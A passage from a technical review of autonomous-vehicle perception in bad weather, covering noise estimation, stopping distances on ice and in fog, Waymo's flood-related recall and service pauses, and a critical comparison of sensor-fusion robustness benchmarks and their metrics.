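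This table gives the results for a filter that keeps its original gain of 0.5:

| What has risen ninefold | Variance of prediction errors | Correlation between successive errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0 | 0 |
| Measurement variance $R$ | 25.3 | −0.21 |
| Process variance $Q$ | 14.7 | +0.36 |
| Both | 36.0 | 0 |

If $S$ is the variance of the prediction errors and $C$ is the average product of successive ones, the measurement variance is

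$$R = (1-K)S - C$$

When both variances have risen, this gives 0.5 × 36 − 0 = 18, which is correct. The process variance follows from

$$Q = K(2-K)(S-R) - K^2R$$

which gives 0.75 × 18 − 0.25 × 18 = 9.

A correlation calculated from $n$ measurements has a random error of roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the method needs about 90 measurements to distinguish a value of −0.21 clearly from zero. At ten measurements a second, that takes nine seconds. A car at 15 m/s travels 135 m in that time and could already have crossed a patch of ice.

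The formulas also assume that the sensor's errors are independent from one measurement to the next. If a cloud of spray makes an object seem too close for several scans in a row, the prediction errors have the same sign. The filter would then wrongly attribute these errors to unpredictable motion.

A second sensor can provide a faster check. If a camera and a radar measure the same object at the same moment, any disagreement must come from the sensors or their calibration, because the object has only one position. If they agree with each other but not with the prediction, the object or the car has probably moved unexpectedly. The check fails if both sensors make the same error, which can happen when the car misestimates its own motion, since that mistake can affect data from every sensor.

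### Stopping within the sensing range

Poor grip increases the distance a car needs to stop, and poor sensing reduces the distance at which it can detect an obstacle. On a flat road, the stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t$ is the delay before braking, $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is 9.81 m/s². At 15 m/s (54 km/h), a delay of 0.5 s uses up 7.5 m. Braking takes another 16 m at a friction of 0.7, or 57 m at 0.2. The totals are about 24 m and 65 m.

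Fog with a visibility of about 50 m can reduce a lidar's range to roughly 25 m. On a dry road, the car can just stop within that distance. On ice in clear air, it needs 65 m to stop, but it can still do so in time if it detects the obstacle from 100 m away. With both fog and ice, the car has lost only a sixth of its speed when it reaches the obstacle, at 12.5 m/s. To stop within 25 m on the ice, it would have to drive at no more than about 9 m/s, or 32 km/h.

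Even the result for fog on a dry road is optimistic. If the software needs another half-second of scans to confirm a faint obstacle, the car travels another 7.5 m and hits it.

Curves make low grip more dangerous because steering and braking share the same friction. Yang and colleagues write this limit as

$$\sqrt{a_x^2 + a_y^2} \le \mu g$$

where $a_x$ is the acceleration from braking or speeding up and $a_y$ is the sideways acceleration from turning. At a friction of 0.2, the total available is 1.96 m/s². A car driving at 50 km/h around a curve with a radius of 100 m uses 1.93 m/s² just to stay in its lane. That leaves less than 0.4 m/s² for braking, compared with about 7.6 m/s² on a dry road with a friction of 0.8. Detecting an obstacle halfway round the curve is then of little use, so the car has to slow down before it enters.

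### Adapting to grip and visibility

Yang and colleagues came close to testing grip and visibility together. They built a controller that adapts to both and tested it in CARLA. Every two seconds, a vision-language model uses the front camera image to label the road surface, weather, time of day and lighting. The software converts the labels into a friction coefficient and a visibility score from 0 to 1. A conventional controller then steers and brakes within limits set by those two numbers.

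Lower friction reduces how hard the controller may brake or turn, and lengthens the gap it must keep to the car ahead. Poor visibility adds a further margin to the gap:

$$\Delta = (d_0 + \tau v)(1-o)^{\alpha}$$

Here $o$ is the visibility score, $d_0$ and $\tau$ set the size of the margin, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. An exponent below 1 makes a moderate loss of visibility add a lot to the margin, although the paper describes the increase as small. With $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, losing a quarter of the visibility adds half of the full margin.

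In the main test, a car ahead braked hard to a stop. The simulated vehicle passed if it stopped at a safe distance without leaving its lane. The table gives the percentage of successful runs, with 18 runs in each cell:

| Controller | Dry road, clear day | Wet road, rainy night | Snowy road, clear night |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety limits | 100 | 50 | 6 |
| Fixed limits for good conditions | 100 | 94 | 50 |
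| Limits adapt to visibility only | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Limits adapt to friction only | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Limits adapt to both | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Adapting to friction raised the success rate on snow from 9 of 18 runs to all 18. In a separate test with no car ahead, controllers that assumed good grip completed 6 of 18 snowy runs, while the adaptive controller completed all 18 by slowing before curves.

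The evidence for adapting to visibility is much weaker, since 94% and 100% differ by only one failed run, too few to establish an effect. Yang and colleagues plausibly explain the difference by noting that a longer gap allows gentler braking, which leaves more friction for steering. If they are right, adapting to poor visibility can also prevent a loss of grip.

The experiment also doesn't vary grip and visibility independently. The wet road always came with a rainy night, and the snowy road with a clear, well-lit night. A full test would repeat the same braking scene with good and poor grip, each in good and poor visibility, to show whether poor grip and poor visibility together are worse than their separate effects would suggest.

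The experiment also doesn't test a fusion detector. When the simulated vehicle followed another car at constant speed, the non-adaptive controllers kept almost the same gap in fog as in clear air, about 24 m, so the fog evidently didn't disturb their distance measurements. The adaptive controller widened its gap to 41 m because of the "dense fog" label. The study therefore shows that a car can respond sensibly to a correct description of the weather, but not that it can drive safely with the faulty detections such weather causes.

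That description comes from a camera, which bad weather can also degrade. After training on images from the CARLA simulator, the vision-language model labelled all four conditions correctly in 98.3% of test images from the same simulator, up from 42.5%. The only surface labels are dry, wet and snow, so the system would probably label black ice as a dry or wet road and assume far too much grip.

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. In *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), it says its software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and that its cars adjust their speed, acceleration and braking when they detect low traction. Each car also shares weather data with the rest of the local fleet, which could warn other cars about ice before they reach it. The company reports tens of thousands of miles of driving in snow, as well as tests on closed tracks and in simulation,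 but gives no stopping distances or failure rates.

### How robotaxi operators restrict service

Operators can also choose not to drive in dangerous weather. Zhang and colleagues describe a driverless shuttle at the University of Michigan that stopped running whenever rain or snow required continuous use of the windscreen wipers. This crude rule covers poor visibility and poor grip without measuring either, but it would miss black ice on a clear morning. General Motors prohibited using its Super Cruise driver-assistance system on slippery roads and in rain, sleet, fog, ice or snow.

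Workshops held for the Ohio track tests found no clear guidelines for when an automated trip should start or continue in bad weather, according to USDOT.

Waymo restricts where and when its cars operate. In December 2025, it paused service in the San Francisco Bay Area because of a flash flood warning (KTVU, *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*). Flooding has since exposed a weakness in the cars' decisions more than in their sensors. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on.

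Waymo told the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that it was recalling the driving system in 3,791 vehicles because the system might slow but not stop for such water on faster roads. As an interim measure, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where the flood risk was high. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May.

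Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo also stopped service that month in Atlanta, while it worked on software for detecting flooded roads, and in Dallas and Houston, ahead of forecast storms. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* also lists Austin among the affected cities. The work on flood detection suggests that Waymo thought its perception could be improved, even though the car in April had detected the water.

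On 18 November 2026, Waymo suspended service across the Bay Area because of heavy rain and local flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). The company had already scaled back operations that morning, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026), but some cars were still on the road. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several couldn't get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

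Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) collects more detailed local reports. One car stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole and blocked one of the few passable lanes. A passenger said his car had pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half. Another car stopped at a junction, and remote staff took half an hour to move it to the side.

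These reports don't show that perception failed. A car that stops in front of a flood may have detected the water correctly and had no safe route around it. It may instead have misjudged the depth, which is hard to see from above, or followed a rule that was too cautious. In April the error was to keep driving, while in November the cars stopped and blocked traffic. It isn't known whether changes made after the recall contributed to the November stops.

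Five days later, Waymo paused Bay Area service again, this time before the bad weather arrived. The company cited forecasts of severe storms, exceptionally high tides and public safety advisories, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). City officials had asked everyone to avoid nonessential travel, so we can infer little from the pause about what the cars could have handled. California's separate ban on Waymo cars using freeways, imposed earlier that month, followed incidents involving a construction zone and a police blockade.

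Snow will be a different test for robotaxis in Detroit. Waymo and Tesla both had cars on the city's streets by November 2026, according to WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026). Waymo's cars combine cameras, lidar and radar, while Tesla's use only cameras. Their safety records over the winter will be hard to compare unless both companies publish when they kept their cars off the road. A fleet that stays parked during every snowstorm could have fewer crashes even if its sensors and software were worse.

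## What do fusion robustness benchmarks measure?

A robustness benchmark measures how much accuracy a trained model loses under a fixed set of bad conditions. Some benchmarks are *corruption suites*, in which software alters recordings made in mostly clear weather, for example by adding fog or deleting lidar points. Others are datasets recorded in real fog, rain or snow.

Corruption suites simulate weather while keeping the scene and labels the same, so the realism of the weather depends on the software. In datasets recorded in real weather, the roads and traffic usually change along with the weather.

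### How to build a corruption suite

The method comes from research on image classification. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) applied it to object detection, with 15 kinds of image alteration (*corruptions*), each at five strengths (*severities*). Under the paper's rules, developers should not train a model on the test corruptions, because the aim is to measure how well the model handles faults it has never encountered.

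A team building a fusion benchmark first chooses the corruptions, such as fog, missing camera images or a misaligned lidar. It then sets their severity, ideally in physical units such as metres of visibility.

The hardest part is applying a corruption consistently to every sensor it would affect. *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) starts with the lidar fog simulation by Hahner and colleagues and converts its settings into matching fog for the camera images. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) describes its test only as giving the camera and lidar the same severity level. If level 2 means thick fog for the camera but thin fog for the lidar, the test misrepresents how differently the same weather affects the two sensors, which matters a great deal for fusion. None of the suites described here alters radar data, so they can't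 measure how much radar helps.

Next, the team runs detectors with frozen parameters, usually the versions that their developers published, and doesn't retrain them. Finally, it combines the scores. The simplest summary is the *retention ratio*, which is a model's score under corruption divided by its score on clean data. For corruption $c$ with $S$ severities, the average is

$$R_c = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{M_{c,s}}{M_{\text{clean}}}$$

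where $M$ is an accuracy score such as mAP or NDS. Averaging $R_c$ over all the corruptions gives a single number for each model. Beemelmanns and colleagues call this ratio *resistance ability*. Other benchmarks call it a *resilience rate* or *resilience score*.

### KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Robo3D

*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) introduces 27 corruptions, each with five severities. Four imitate weather: snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight. The others imitate sensor noise, motion errors, unusual object shapes and poor alignment between sensors. The researchers applied them to validation data from KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo to create KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. KITTI-C has only 24 of the corruptions, partly because KITTI lacks the position and timing data that some of the other three need.

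Dong and colleagues conclude that lidar-camera fusion is generally more robust than a single sensor. In simulated weather, fusion was more robust on nuScenes-C but not on KITTI-C. The KITTI-C scores below are AP for cars at the moderate difficulty level, and the nuScenes-C scores are mAP.

| Benchmark and detector | Clean | Snow | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI-C, PV-RCNN (lidar) | 84.39 | 52.35 | 51.58 | 79.47 |
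| KITTI-C, Focals Conv (lidar and camera) | 85.88 | 34.77 | 41.30 | 44.55 |
| nuScenes-C, CenterPoint (lidar) | 59.28 | 55.90 | 56.08 | 43.78 |
| nuScenes-C, BEVFusion (lidar and camera) | 68.45 | 62.84 | 66.13 | 54.10 |

On KITTI-C, both fusion detectors did worse in fog than all six lidar-only detectors. Dong and colleagues explain that a fusion detector receives corrupted data from both sensors. To check this, they added noise to the camera and lidar data at the same time, and the fusion detector Focals Conv did worse than lidar-only detectors, which don't use camera data.

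The two benchmarks also give different results for snow. PointPillars, a lidar detector, lost 53% of its score in snow on KITTI-C but less than 1% on nuScenes-C. Dong and colleagues suggest that the bad weather in the nuScenes training data helped, but those data contain rain and no snow. The difference in lidar may matter more, because Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Robo3D*, also found that detectors trained on 64-beam lidar data were less robust to snow than those trained on the sparser 32-beam data of nuScenes. Scoring may contribute too, since some small errors in a box's position count as misses under KITTI's rules but not under those of nuScenes.

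"Snow" can mean very different things in benchmarks built on the same dataset. BEVFusion kept 92% of its clean mAP in the nuScenes-C snow test, averaged over five severities. In the snow test by Zhang, Wang and Zuo, which also uses nuScenes and five severities, a version of BEVFusion kept only 43%.

One corruption in nuScenes-C is relevant to the ego-motion errors that slippery roads cause. It adds small random errors to the car's estimated position and heading. Under this corruption, BEVFusion's mAP fell from 68.45 to 27.57, and CenterPoint's fell to 11.02. Both models lost much more mAP than they did in any of the simulated weather. The benchmark doesn't combine these errors with snow, although the two can occur together in real driving.

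Robo3D covers only lidar and applies eight corruptions at three severities each. The corruptions include fog, snow and wet ground, as well as *crosstalk*, which is interference from other cars' lidars, and *incomplete echo*, which removes points from vehicles and bicycles to imitate dark paint. Kong and colleagues tested 34 models and acknowledge that they included no fusion models and did not combine corruptions.

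An early fusion benchmark, *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2023), found that the methods it tested could fail when the lidar malfunctioned. Another early benchmark, *Benchmarking Robustness of AI-Enabled Multi-sensor Fusion Systems* (2023), tested seven systems on eleven corruptions, and all seven did poorly in fog.

Different benchmarks use the same dataset names. Robo3D has its own KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, which differ from those of Dong and colleagues. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), a camera benchmark, has a third nuScenes-C with eight corruptions. Researchers still use Dong and colleagues' versions, which have 27 corruptions, for example in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026). A nuScenes-C score can therefore be interpreted only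 if the paper specifies the version.

### MultiCorrupt

Beemelmanns and colleagues applied ten corruptions to the nuScenes validation data, each at three severities:

| Corruption | Sensors altered | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, visibility | both | 300 m | 150 m | 50 m |
| Snow, snowfall | both | 5 mm/h | 35 mm/h | 70 mm/h |
| Motion blur, spread of random shifts | both | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
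| Temporal misalignment, chance of an old frame | both | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Spatial misalignment, angle and share of data | both | 1°, 20% | 2°, 40% | 3°, 60% |
| Missing camera, chance of losing an image | camera | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Darkness, noise setting | camera | 25 | 12 | 5 |
| Brightness, amount added | camera | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Fewer points, share removed | lidar | 70% | 80% | 90% |
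| Fewer beams, number left of 32 | lidar | 16 | 8 | 4 |

The fog levels cover a reasonable range, but the snow levels are extreme. If both teams measure snowfall the same way, snow level 3 is seven times the 10 mm per hour that Zhang and colleagues link to visibility below 100 m.

The team ran five published lidar-camera detectors. The table gives each one's clean NDS and its retention ratio for four of the corruptions and for all ten:

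| Detector | Clean NDS | Fog | Snow | Missing camera | Fewer beams | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMT | 72.90 | 0.806 | 0.833 | 0.974 | 0.786 | 0.865 |
| SparseFusion | 73.15 | 0.767 | 0.770 | 0.954 | 0.689 | 0.834 |
| BEVFusion | 71.44 | 0.752 | 0.774 | 0.974 | 0.676 | 0.830 |
| TransFusion | 70.84 | 0.754 | 0.748 | 0.985 | 0.633 | 0.824 |
| DeepInteraction | 69.09 | 0.583 | 0.759 | 0.842 | 0.655 | 0.795 |

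Four of the five detectors kept at least 95% of their NDS when camera images were missing, but all five lost more than 20% when the lidar had fewer beams. This fits the evidence that fusion networks rely heavily on lidar. TransFusion, which selects its initial candidate object locations from lidar alone, lost the most with fewer beams.

Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute CMT's lead partly to treating the sensors as separate inputs and to training with sensors sometimes missing. They blame DeepInteraction's poor result on mixing the two sensors early and with equal weight. These explanations are plausible, but the detectors differ in too many other ways to confirm them. For example, CMT uses images of 1,600 by 640 pixels, while BEVFusion uses images of 704 by 256.

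The benchmark's second score, *relative resistance ability*, compares each detector with a baseline, in this case BEVFusion:

$$\text{RRA}_c = \frac{\sum_s M_{c,s}}{\sum_s M^{\text{base}}_{c,s}} - 1$$

SparseFusion has a slightly lower retention ratio than BEVFusion in snow, 0.770 against 0.774. But its clean score is higher and it is still more accurate in snow, so its relative resistance is +1.9%.

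### MSC-Bench

*MSC-Bench* (2025), by Hao, Liu and colleagues, adds cases in which the cameras and lidar have different faults at the same time. It also uses nuScenes, to which it applies 16 corruptions. Five affect both sensors and have the same settings as in MultiCorrupt: fog, snow, motion blur and the two kinds of misalignment. Another five affect only one sensor, and the remaining six each pair a camera fault with a lidar fault. In one of these pairs, the car loses two to five of its six cameras ("camera crash") and 8 to 20 of its 32 lidar beams ("cross sensor").

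The table gives retention ratios for NDS as percentages:

| Detector | Fog | Snow | Camera crash | Cross sensor | Both faults | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMT | 80.4 | 83.2 | 71.7 | 65.2 | 47.7 | 67.2 |
| IS-Fusion | 75.5 | 72.0 | 69.2 | 47.4 | 38.1 | 62.1 |
| TransFusion | 76.2 | 72.6 | 71.5 | 39.8 | 37.9 | 60.1 |
| SparseFusion | 74.8 | 73.4 | 66.3 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 60.1 |
| DeepInteraction | 75.0 | 75.9 | 62.0 | 45.4 | 33.8 | 59.0 |
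| BEVFusion | 75.3 | 75.2 | 64.5 | 30.3 | 30.3 | 54.9 |

CMT came first again. IS-Fusion had the highest clean NDS, 74.0, but kept only 62% of it on average. Losing both cameras and lidar beams left every detector with less than half of its clean score.

In fog and snow, MSC-Bench and MultiCorrupt give nearly the same retention ratios for the five detectors they share, except for DeepInteraction in fog. It kept 58% of its NDS in MultiCorrupt and 75% in MSC-Bench, although the settings and its clean score were the same. The cause isn't clear.

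BEVFusion's results are stranger, because losing most of its cameras lowered its score by about 35% when the lidar was working but not when the lidar was also faulty. For all three lidar faults, the scores with and without camera failures match to within about 0.01 points. This may be because camera data were already missing or unused in the runs labelled as lidar faults. The score for camera crash also looks too low, since Essl and colleagues found that BEVFusion kept 76% of its NDS with no cameras. Errors in BEVFusion's scores would affect the whole comparison, because it is the baseline. CMT's average advantage over it is 33% in MSC-Bench and 7% in MultiCorrupt, though the different mix of corruptions also contributes to the difference.

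Hao and colleagues also tested four models that build high-definition maps, which mark lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings. Snow was by far their worst weather. They kept only 20 to 24% of their clean mAP, while the object detectors kept 72 to 83% of their NDS in the same snow. Hao and colleagues suggest that snow hides the road and weakens its lidar reflections. (Their text gives 19 to 24 as the models' mAP in snow, but the table shows that these are retention ratios. The actual mAP was about 12 to 18.)

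The map models did well with incomplete echo, keeping 82 to 97%. But if the fault works as it does in Robo3D, it removes points only from vehicles and bicycles, which a map leaves out anyway. In that case, the result is weak evidence that the map models are robust.

### How the metric can change the ranking

Kong and colleagues' main score in Robo3D is *corruption error*, which compares a model's errors with those of a baseline:

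$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_s (1-M_{c,s})}{\sum_s (1-M^{\text{base}}_{c,s})}$$

Here $M$ runs from 0 to 1, and a lower CE is better. Published figures are CE multiplied by 100, so PointPillars' average of 110.7 on Robo3D's version of KITTI-C means about 11% more error than the baseline, a version of CenterPoint. Dong and colleagues use a similar name, *relative corruption error*, for a different measure, the share of its clean score that a model loses, which equals one minus the retention ratio.

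Suppose fog lowers model A's score from 70 to 49 and model B's from 60 to 48, while a baseline scores 45 in the same fog:

| | Clean | Fog | Retention ratio | Corruption error | Relative resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 49 | 0.70 | 51/55 = 0.93 | +8.9% |
| Model B | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 52/55 = 0.95 | +6.7% |

B is more robust by retention ratio, but A is more robust by the other two scores. B has the better ratio because its accuracy in clear air was lower to begin with. A is more accurate in both clear air and fog, so it is the better choice if accuracy is all that matters.

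Real models can also rank differently on retention than on score. In the snow of nuScenes-C, PointPillars kept 99.6% of its mAP but scored only 27.57, while BEVFusion kept 92% and scored 62.84. HIMap had the worst average retention ratio of the map models in MSC-Bench but the second-best relative score, because its clean mAP was much higher than the others'.

Corruption error and relative resistance always rank models the same way on a single test, since both depend only on the score under corruption. Their rankings can differ when a benchmark averages several corruptions. Suppose the baseline scores 80 in rain and 20 in fog, model C scores 84 and 20, and model D scores 80 and 22. C has the better average corruption error, 0.90 against 0.99, because it removes a fifth of the baseline's errors in rain. D has the better average relative resistance, +5% against +2.5%, because its two-point gain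 in fog is 10% of the baseline's score there. Corruption error therefore gives more weight to gains in conditions the baseline handles well, while relative resistance favors gains where the baseline does badly.

| Score | Better if | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Score under corruption | higher | how much accuracy the corruption cost |
| Retention ratio | higher | how accurate the model is |
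| Corruption error | lower | clean accuracy, and how good the baseline is |
| Relative resistance | higher | clean accuracy, and how good the baseline is |

A paper that reports the clean score and the raw score for every corruption and severity lets readers calculate all of these for themselves.

### What the averages hide

A benchmark's overall score may depend little on performance in bad weather. Only two of MultiCorrupt's ten corruptions and two of MSC-Bench's 16 are fog or snow, and neither suite tests rain. In MSC-Bench, IS-Fusion ranks second overall but last by average retention ratio in fog and snow. BEVFusion ranks last overall but third in fog and snow, though less than two points separate the last five detectors. By actual NDS, IS-Fusion ranks second in fog and snow too, because its clean score is the highest.

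Averaging scores over severity levels can hide a large drop at one level. Hao and colleagues report that detectors performed well in fog at levels 1 and 2, but their performance fell sharply at level 3. Retention ratios of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40 would average 0.75, which suggests a moderate loss even though the detector lost more than half its score in the thickest fog.

NDS can also make a loss look smaller than it is, because only half of it comes from mAP. The other half scores the quality of matched boxes, which is 74.16 for BEVFusion, given its clean mAP of 68.72 and clean NDS of 71.44. If fog halved BEVFusion's mAP to 34.36 but left the quality of the remaining matches unchanged, its NDS would be 54.26, a retention ratio of 0.76.

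The standard scores also weight every corruption and severity equally. Light fog is much more common on real roads than fog with 50 m visibility, but the thicker fog may be more dangerous. An operator could weight the scores by how often its cars drive in each condition and how much harm an error would cause there, but these suites don't provide those weights.

Many of the tests also damage a whole sensor or spread the damage at random. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) points out that real damage is often local. A water drop may blur one patch of an image, and dirt may block one wedge of a lidar's view. The model should ignore the damaged area and keep using the rest, but a test that removes whole cameras can't measure whether it does.

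### Datasets recorded in real weather

K-Radar, MUSES and DSERT-RoLL all include real fog, rain and snow, but they differ in their sensors and in what a model has to predict:

| | K-Radar | MUSES | DSERT-RoLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 35,000 frames | 2,500 labelled images | 22,000 frames |
| Cameras | surround | one colour, one event | stereo colour, thermal and event |
| Lidar | yes | yes | short-range and long-range |
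| Radar | 4D | scanning, no height | 4D |
| Weather | normal, overcast, fog, rain, sleet, light and heavy snow | clear, fog, rain, snow | clear, fog, light and heavy rain, light and heavy snow |
| Labels | 3D boxes up to 120 m, object tracks | class and object for each pixel | 2D and 3D boxes, object tracks |
| Main task | 3D detection | image segmentation | 2D and 3D detection |

K-Radar is the most widely used of the three in the fusion studies described here. Paek and colleagues labelled 93,300 objects in five classes. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AW-MoE* that the dataset contains far fewer samples of bad weather than of normal weather. They also fine-tuned a lidar-radar detector on one kind of weather at a time. The detector improved in that weather and got worse in others, so a single score for all bad weather can combine a gain in snow with a loss in fog.

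*MUSES* (Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues, 2024) contains drives recorded in Switzerland and covers weather conditions much more evenly. Of the 2,500 labelled samples, 500 come from clear days, about 333 each from foggy, rainy and snowy days, and 250 each from clear, foggy, rainy and snowy nights. The task is *panoptic segmentation*, in which the model assigns a class to every pixel and separates individual objects such as neighbouring cars. The sensors include an event camera, which records brightness changes at each pixel instead of complete images.

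MUSES labels 2D images because the lidar data from bad weather were too poor for 3D labels. Annotators first labelled each image on its own, then revised the labels using lidar data, event-camera data, neighbouring frames and a recording of the same place on a clear day. The revised labels include some objects that are nearly invisible in the image, so a model loses points for missing them. The clear-day recording helps only with fixed things such as roads and signs, because the traffic had changed.

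The two rounds also show where people were unsure. If a pixel's class changed between rounds or remained unknown, the dataset marks it as difficult. Unlike ordinary segmentation scores, one version of the task gives a model some credit for an error there if the model correctly predicts that the pixel is difficult.

MUSES has the same mix of conditions in its training, validation and test data, so its standard split measures performance in weather the model was trained on. MUSES also captures little of the effect of dirty sensors, because the team treated the sensor covers with a water-repellent coating and wiped them regularly.

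*DSERT-RoLL* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2026) has the widest range of sensors of the three. The same vehicle carried all of them, so researchers can compare, for example, a thermal camera with 4D radar in the same fog. The official split has 132 driving sequences for training and 58 for validation, according to *Beyond the Camera* (2026). The 58 validation sequences cover six weather conditions, so a few unusual roads could strongly affect the score for any one condition.

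*Beyond the Camera* uses DSERT-RoLL for a different task, forecasting what the colour camera, thermal camera and lidar will record over the next two seconds. It reports camera results both for all test clips and for only those in which something is visible in the camera image. The distinction matters because an all-white image in fog may be easy to forecast, so a good score on it would not demonstrate scene understanding.

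### ObsDriveBench

When a detector reports no cars, the road may be empty or the detector may be unable to see. Ordinary detection scores don't test whether it can distinguish between the two. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models on this distinction with direct questions, using real recordings from K-Radar.

For each object and each sensor, the benchmark has an *observability* label: 2 if the sensor observes the object fully, 1 if partially and 0 if not at all. In fog, a distant car might be 0 for the camera, 1 for lidar and 2 for radar. The models receive the camera images along with lidar and radar data drawn as top-down pictures, then answer multiple-choice questions of three kinds:

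- **Observability.** How well does a given sensor observe this object, which sensor observes it best, and do the sensors agree?
- **Spatial understanding.** Which object in the top-down view matches the one in the camera image, do the two views show the same layout, and could the object get in the car's way?
- **Decisions.** Where is the main risk, what cautious action should the car take, and is a proposed path safe?

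The benchmark has more than 14,000 training questions from about 1,400 frames and more than 13,000 test questions from about 1,300 frames. The models that Yan and colleagues tested had trouble judging what each sensor could observe and tracking where objects were. Many chose cautious actions but could not reliably identify the source of the danger or a safe path. A model that always answers "slow down" could do well on some of the decision questions without understanding the scene, so the separate scores are more informative than an overall average.

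Two vision-language models produced the first observability labels and questions, and a third refined them. Human annotators then checked every question against the sensor data and K-Radar's original 3D boxes and corrected the faulty ones. The pass rate in the final check was at least 97% for all three kinds of question. Still, deciding whether an object in a sparse point cloud is "partially" or "fully" observable takes judgement, and the annotators saw the proposed answer first.

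Wrong answers can also have causes other than bad weather. Vision-language models may have seen few top-down radar images in training and could misread them on a clear day too. Comparing each model's scores in normal and bad weather helps to separate these causes. Yan and colleagues say that multiple-choice accuracy doesn't measure how well a model would drive.

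## Do benchmark scores predict performance in real weather?

Scores in synthetic weather only roughly predict performance in real weather. For camera-only models, they help predict which model will do better, though much less so in fog. They poorly predict how much accuracy a model will lose. For fusion detectors, there is too little evidence to tell whether even the rankings hold in real weather.

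Anyone who picks a detector by its benchmark score assumes that stronger simulated weather is harder for the detector, that the average score reflects the conditions that matter, and that the benchmark degrades sensor data the way real weather does. Each assumption is wrong at least some of the time.

### Is stronger weather always harder?

Ke, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SenseWeather*, tested this in simulated industrial sites such as docks. They fixed ten camera viewpoints and varied only the weather, setting rain, snow, dust and fog each at ten intensity levels from 0.1 to 1.0, for a total of 400 images. Five detectors searched the images for objects named in a text prompt.

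The average pixel difference from the clear image rose almost steadily with intensity in all four kinds of weather. Detection accuracy depended only weakly on intensity, and often rose as intensity increased, when it should have fallen.

Severe conditions did reduce accuracy overall. On a separate set of 625 images, taken in darkness or in weather of at least 0.8 intensity, the best detector's AP was 30.9, versus 42.1 on clear versions of the same images. The five detectors' scores were 15% to 38% lower than on the clear versions. So the intensity setting distinguishes severe weather from clear weather, but it doesn't measure difficulty in between.

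Image damage was no better as a predictor of detector performance. Ke and colleagues also trained software to remove the weather from images. When they gave the software depth and infrared data, the best detector's AP on the restored images rose from 35.7 to 41.1. On another set of images, however, the average pixel error after restoration rose from 42.9 to 50.6. The extra data apparently helped the detector while making the images less like the clear originals.

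Each score behind the intensity result comes from only ten images. Images in the larger set contained 1.3 target objects on average. If the ten images were similar, they contained about 13 targets in total, and finding one more would raise recall by about 8 percentage points. Noise of that size could hide a steady decline. Rain and snow also changed the images much less than fog and dust did, so even their highest settings may have been fairly easy.

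Accuracy fell at every step in the larger simulation by Panwar and colleagues, which sets fog by its visibility in metres. But visibility figures are comparable only if everyone defines visibility the same way. The fault-injection software by Possenti and colleagues defines it as the distance at which 2% of contrast remains, rather than 5%. Under the 2% definition, fog with a visibility of 50 m is about 30% denser, and a lidar pulse reflected from a car 30 m away keeps 0.9% of its energy instead of 2.7%. The word "fog" is ambiguous too. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) points out that general image benchmarks use it for an effect designed to stress a model, while driving simulations usually calculate fog from distance, scene geometry and light.

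Even when a test uses real water, its rain setting can be misleading. According to *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, a French fog and rain chamber set to 17, 50, 101 and 175 mm per hour delivered about 19, 39, 83 and 139 mm per hour. In one lidar test there, the number of points on a target fell as the rain setting rose, then partly recovered at 120 mm per hour. The researchers who ran the test attributed the recovery to different nozzles, which changed the size and spread of the drops.

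### What one average hides

*Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) searches for the exact combinations of weather in which a detector stops being good enough. Its results show that an average score can hide these combinations. However, the detectors use only cameras, and software added the weather to the images, so the results do not show how a fusion detector performs in real fog.

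The team edited fog, darkness, rain, falling snow and lying snow into KITTI images, each at nine levels from 0 to 1. They combined up to three effects per image, but never rain with falling snow. This produced 4,201 settings, including clear weather, for the same 7,481 images. A detector passed a setting if its F1 score was at least 0.65, a threshold that all three detectors met on the clear images.

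| Detector | F1, clear | F1, fog 0.5 and darkness 1.0 | Settings passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 0.643 | 3,007 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 0.663 | 2,266 |
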